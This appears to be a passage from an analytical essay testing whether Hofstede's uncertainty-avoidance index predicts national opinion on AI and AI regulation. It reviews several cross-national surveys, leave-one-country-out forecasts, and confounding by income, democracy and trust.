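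A researcher needs about 29 countries to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual standard of significance. For a correlation of 0.3, the researcher needs about 85, more than the 76 countries and regions in Hofstede's books. A survey of the same 43 scored countries as the Melbourne study could reliably detect a correlation of about 0.4. Adding one question about a pause to such a survey, with the pause's length and enforcement spelled out, would be enough to test whether the index correlates that strongly with opinion on extreme-risk measures.

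## What predicts opinion on AI better

In the recent polls, Hofstede's index predicted national opinion no better than a guess that ignores culture. Perhaps national opinion on AI is hard to predict, or perhaps other variables predict it better. Several studies make it possible to check, but nearly all of them measure attitudes to AI rather than support for regulation, so a variable that predicts well in them may still not predict support for regulation.

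### Optimism about science

*Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) uses a Pew Research Center telephone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies from the winter of 2019–20. Among respondents who said AI had been either mostly good or mostly bad for society, 65% said good.

Respondents' view of science was the best personal predictor of their opinion of AI. They could say that the effects of science on society were mostly negative, equally positive and negative, or mostly positive. Each step up multiplied the odds of a favourable view of AI by 1.72, enough to raise a 65% chance of calling AI good to about 76%. Trust in institutions such as the government, the military and the news media was a close second, with each point on a four-point scale multiplying the odds by 1.66. The view of science was a significant predictor within 19 of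 the 20 economies, and trust within 17.

Where people lived explained about 5% of the variance in opinion, compared with 2% for their view of science, so there are national differences for a cultural score to explain. Rice and Wu did not include Hofstede's index. They use "uncertainty" to mean what people don't yet know about an innovation, which information and trust can reduce, rather than a lasting cultural trait.

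Optimism about science was also the strongest predictor in a different survey five years later. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 countries, where fieldwork began in 2024 or 2025. The outcome was whether people thought AI was good or bad for humanity. Of the 33,803 who chose one or the other, about 57% said good.

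Flanders and Nungsari trained a machine-learning model to predict whether people think AI is good or bad from 287 survey items, none of them about AI. They judged it by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen person who thinks AI is good than to a randomly chosen person who thinks it is bad. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The full model reached 0.769, which fell to 0.747 without the question on whether science and technology make the world better or worse. The drop is small, but many of the other 286 items overlap with that question. Flanders and Nungsari also fitted separate models for each country, and the question was among the ten leading predictors at least once in all 24 countries, which no other question came close to matching.

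Flanders and Nungsari also sorted respondents into 11 profiles by their values and social position, without using their answers on AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged from 49% among religious social traditionalists to 62% among secular people who favour private choice. But differences between profiles accounted for only 0.7% of the variation between individuals. People with broadly similar values disagreed about AI almost as much as people in general, so Flanders and Nungsari advise against inferring a public's receptivity from "a generic national culture score".

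It's not very surprising that people who like technology like AI, since the two questions are similar and the same people answered both in the same interview. The predictor also has limited practical value. A researcher has to run a poll to learn how a country feels about science, and could ask about AI directly in the same poll, whereas Hofstede's index is appealing because it already exists.

### Leaving a country out

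Flanders and Nungsari also ran the closest test in this literature to real forecasting. They trained a model on 23 countries, used it to predict individual answers in the remaining one, and repeated this until they had left out each country once. Most published models are tested, if at all, on new people from countries already in the training data. Leaving out a whole country is closer to predicting opinion in a country that nobody has polled.

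On this test, the models' average AUC across the 24 countries was 0.654, compared with 0.731 for models trained on people from the same country. They therefore lost about a third of their advantage over chance. Results ranged from 0.482, slightly worse than chance, to 0.747. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco the AUC was below 0.55, so models trained on other countries were almost useless there.

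A likely reason is that the main predictor, optimism about science, doesn't work in those four countries. Flanders and Nungsari grouped countries by their mix of values, and these four make up the group they call religious-traditional. In the most secular group, people who were one standard deviation more optimistic about science were about 14 percentage points more likely to judge AI favourably. In the religious-traditional group, the relation was, if anything, slightly negative.

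This group had the least optimism about science but the highest share of favourable views of AI, 66%. That figure excludes people who had not heard of AI or gave no opinion, who were especially common in Indonesia and Egypt. A forecast based on optimism about science would have ranked this group last of the three. The best predictor of individual opinion can therefore fail badly on national averages, which is the reverse of the ecological fallacy.

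The grouping also doesn't match Hofstede's scale well. The secular group includes Singapore (8) and Greece (112), which are at opposite ends of the scale, as well as Sweden (29) and Japan (92).

This test is not a fair one for the index, because AUC measures how well a model ranks people within a country, and everyone in a country has the same index value. A model that used only the index would give every Greek the same prediction and score 0.5, even if it predicted the Greek average perfectly. To test the index fairly, a researcher has to fit the model without some countries, then measure its error in predicting their national averages.

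### Democracy and income

Democracy scores and national income are fairer comparisons for Hofstede's scores, because they too are available without a poll. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compares national averages from the 47-country Melbourne and KPMG survey with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10. The outcomes are three attitudes: acceptance of AI, how trustworthy people think it is, and their willingness to rely on it.

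People in more democratic countries were less accepting of AI, trusted it less and saw it as less trustworthy. The Democracy Index alone explained 49% of the variation between countries in acceptance (a correlation of about −0.70), 60% in perceived trustworthiness and 47% in trust. In the same survey, Hofstede's index had a correlation of only −0.07 with the share of people who thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. The outcomes are not identical, but the Democracy Index was a much stronger predictor. A correlation of 0.70 reduces the typical prediction error by about 28%, while one of 0.07 reduces it by about 0.25%.

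The link with democracy weakened when Kiss and Rosa-García controlled for age, sex, education, national income and AI literacy. A five-point rise on the Democracy Index was then associated with a drop of only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The link remained significant for acceptance and trustworthiness but not for trust.

AI literacy may be the better predictor. Democracy alone explained 49% of the variation in acceptance of AI, and adding literacy raised that to 88%. But the literacy measure comes from the same survey as the acceptance measure and relies partly on how people rate their own AI skills. Enthusiasts may rate themselves generously, and national response styles could push both scores in the same direction.

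Kiss and Rosa-García tested one cultural explanation by adding Minkov and Kaasa's newer individualism index to their models. The relation with democracy stayed negative and significant for acceptance and trustworthiness. This suggests that it does not only reflect individualism, though countries with no score on that index had to be left out. Kiss and Rosa-García did not test uncertainty avoidance. They also fitted their models to all the available countries, so their percentages measure how well the models fit those countries, not how accurately they would forecast opinion in others.

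*WEIRD?* (Howell, 2025), a separate analysis, found a similar pattern in a 2023 survey of 31 countries. How well people thought they understood AI, how far they trusted it and how much change they expected from it were all lower in countries with more education, higher incomes and more developed democratic institutions. In a shorter piece, *WEIRD Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Howell (2025) calls the Democracy Index the most reliable predictor, but gives only the direction of the relationship, not its size. The outcomes in these papers are also attitudes toward AI.

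Although better-educated and richer countries trusted AI less, Howell found that better-educated and richer people generally trusted it more than others in their own country did. The individual data therefore contradict the idea that the national pattern exists because education makes people suspicious of AI.

Howell's own explanation concerns institutions. People in Western democracies rely on formal rules when they deal with strangers, whereas people elsewhere rely more on family and close contacts. A new technology without official assurances may therefore worry people in Western democracies more. Howell also suggests that regulation can change how risky AI seems, whether or not it makes anyone safer. If that's right, demand for AI rules partly reflects the rules people already live under. This account is plausible, but the survey did not test it against Hofstede's, which also predicts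 that some publics will be uneasy without rules.

### What people would prohibit

An older experiment came closer to measuring support for rules. In *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, Ehret (2022) recruited 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China in 2019 for a conjoint experiment. Each respondent saw five pairs of imaginary algorithms and chose which one in each pair should be prohibited. The algorithms differed in features such as how they treated personal data, whether they discriminated, and how likely they were to put people like the respondent out of work.

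Ehret mentions uncertainty avoidance as one possible reason for the differences between countries, but did not test it. Germany ranks high on it, and Ehret notes that China and India may be more willing to take technological risks. The table lists the effects alongside Hofstede's scores. Each effect is how many percentage points more likely people were to choose to prohibit an algorithm with that feature than the baseline version. The bottom row is calculated from the published effects.

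| Country | UAI | Takes data without consent | Discriminates | High risk of unemployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 30 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 35 | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| India | 40 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Germany | 65 | 22 | 17 | 15 |
| Chile | 86 | −3 | 9 | 11 |
| Correlation with UAI | | −0.36 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Taking data without consent had the largest effect in Germany, which fits the theory. It had no significant effect in Chile, which has an even higher uncertainty-avoidance score that Ehret did not mention. The three correlations differ in sign, and none is close to significant with only five countries.

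The algorithm's features were the strongest predictor in this study. The chance of prohibition rose by 22 points in Germany when an algorithm took data without consent, and fell by 13 when it created jobs. The results partly support Ehret's expectation that ethical features would matter more in richer countries, since Germans and Britons reacted more strongly to privacy violations than people in the other three countries. But the samples were small and came from online volunteers, and the Indian sample was mostly urban, educated men.

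The experiment also can't show whether one public wants more prohibition than another, because participants had to prohibit one algorithm in each pair, which fixed the overall rate at 50% in every country. It measures what people want rules to stop. Similarly, in the 2025 seven-country survey, finding AI unpredictable was linked more to what people want rules to do than to whether they want rules.

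### When culture changes another relationship

Wang's *Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in 20 Countries* (2025) tested personal and national characteristics together. Flanders and Nungsari report that both helped to explain how people see AI, but they mention no separate result for uncertainty avoidance.

A meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues (2026) combined earlier studies of people's attitudes to adopting AI and their intentions to do so. According to Flanders and Nungsari, it found that national cultural dimensions change how strongly several of the usual predictors are related to these attitudes and intentions. Their account does not single out uncertainty avoidance. Suppose that believing AI is useful raises the intention to use it by 0.5 points in one culture and 0.3 points in another. To tell which public is keener on AI, we would also need to know how useful each thinks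 it is.

If the index moderates the effects of other predictors, it would have a use that simple correlations don't show, but a researcher couldn't forecast from it alone. The outcome measured is also people's own adoption of AI, which is further from support for regulation than even a general judgement of whether AI is good or bad.

### Confounding

If the index does correlate with opinion somewhere, income is one of the more plausible reasons. Around 1970, IBM employees in poorer countries had fewer comparable jobs to move to and perhaps more to worry about, both of which would have raised their country's uncertainty-avoidance score. People in poorer countries today also tend to be more hopeful about AI. The Economics Observatory suggests this is because workers in richer countries know more about the dangers of information technology, and because generative AI threatens the service jobs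 more common there. Income could therefore be a confounder, a factor that affects both the index and opinion.

If income correlates at −0.4 with the uncertainty-avoidance index and at −0.7 with liking for AI, income alone would produce a correlation of −0.4 × −0.7 = 0.28 between the index and liking for AI.

Confounding can hide a relation as well as create one. The correlation that remains after an adjustment for z is

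r(x, y given z) = [r(x, y) − r(x, z) · r(y, z)] / √[(1 − r(x, z)²)(1 − r(y, z)²)]

With the same invented figures for income and a raw correlation of −0.07, the adjusted correlation is

(−0.07 − 0.28) / √(0.84 × 0.51) ≈ −0.53

On these assumptions, the index would predict wariness about AI fairly well among countries with equal incomes, although it looks irrelevant in the raw data. The near-zero correlations in recent polls therefore show that the index is of little use on its own, but uncertainty avoidance may still be related to opinion.

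### The comparison that would settle it

To find out whether the index adds anything, a researcher would need one survey question on support for AI rules from several dozen countries. The steps are simple:

1. Build a model of national support from income, democracy and trust in institutions.
2. Forecast each country's support from a model fitted to all the others, and average the errors.
3. Add the uncertainty-avoidance index and do it all again.

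If the average error falls, the index contains information about support that the other variables lack. Otherwise, a forecaster can drop the index.

No published study appears to have compared Hofstede's uncertainty-avoidance index with income, democracy and trust as predictors of support for AI regulation, and checked the results by leaving countries out. Wilczek and colleagues used the index and a question on regulation, but they included no measure of income, democracy or trust and left no country out. Flanders and Nungsari left countries out but did not use Hofstede's scores or a question on regulation.

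Rice and Wu's country figures allow a small comparison of predictors of attitudes to AI, since Hofstede has scores for all 20 of their economies. The correlation between the uncertainty-avoidance index and the share of people who call AI good for society is −0.15, or 0.05 without Singapore. A crude alternative predictor is whether an economy is in Asia.

| Forecast for the economy left out | Average error (percentage points) |
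| --- | --- |
| Average of the other 19 | 11.4 |
| Line based on the index | 12.2 |
| Average of the others on the same side of the Asian/non-Asian divide | 7.5 |
| The same, plus the index | 8.1 |

Knowing the continent cuts the error in predicting an economy's opinion on AI by about a third. Adding the uncertainty-avoidance index makes the forecast slightly worse, whether or not the forecast also uses the continent. The five economies most favourable to AI are all Asian, and their index values run from 8 in Singapore to 92 in Japan. Malaysia, the sixth Asian economy, is the exception, and the forecast for it is off by 26 points.

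The split by continent looks more predictive than it should because it was suggested by the results themselves, and being in Asia doesn't explain a country's attitudes. Twenty economies are also too few to rule out a modest contribution from the index. Still, the index doesn't improve on a guess based on continent, so these results don't justify using it to forecast attitudes.

Even if the uncertainty-avoidance index were statistically significant in the full comparison, it might improve predictions of support only slightly. With 43 countries and three other variables, the index would need a correlation of about 0.31 with support, after adjusting for those variables, to be significant. A correlation of that size would reduce the typical prediction error by only about 5%, and estimating one more coefficient would offset some of that gain.

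### What the controls may hide

Defenders of the index can fairly answer some of this by arguing that culture may affect opinion through trust and institutions. If feeling threatened by the unknown makes people suspicious of officials, and that suspicion changes what they think of AI, then distrust is part of how culture affects opinion. A researcher who compares only countries with equal trust would then remove the effect the study was meant to find, a mistake called over-control.

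Correlations alone can't show whether an adjustment removes confounding or hides a real effect. Suppose the index correlates at −0.4 with confidence in officials, confidence correlates at 0.7 with liking for AI, and the index correlates at −0.28 with liking for AI. Adjusting for confidence brings the last correlation to zero. This would happen if uncertainty avoidance made people distrust officials, in which case the adjustment would hide a real effect of culture. It would also happen if culture had no effect and bad government made people both anxious and distrustful.

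Howell writes that causality is impossible to assign when institutions and psychology have developed together, which fits Hofstede's view that each shapes the other. Kiss and Rosa-García repeated their analysis with democracy scores from 2017, to make sure that the AI boom had not changed the scores, and found much the same pattern. But the culture that Hofstede measured in the IBM surveys, more than 40 years earlier, could still have shaped those scores.

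Institutions from before the surveys are safer to adjust for, because the answers given around 1970 can't have caused them. Greece, Portugal and Spain were dictatorships when IBM questioned its staff there, and they score 112, 104 and 86 on uncertainty avoidance. Life under those governments may have made employees tense and careful about rules. A researcher could adjust for how democratic countries were in the 1950s and 1960s, then report the result with and without present-day trust and democracy as added controls. This would show how much the result depends on the choice of controls, but it wouldn't settle the matter, since culture could have shaped the earlier institutions too.

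The reply is about causes, but a forecast doesn't depend on why the index adds nothing once trust and democracy are known. Over-control also can't explain the weak results in the recent polls, where the index had little correlation with opinion before anyone adjusted for other variables. To explain those results, a defender of the index would have to name and measure something else that masks the relation, as income does in the invented example.
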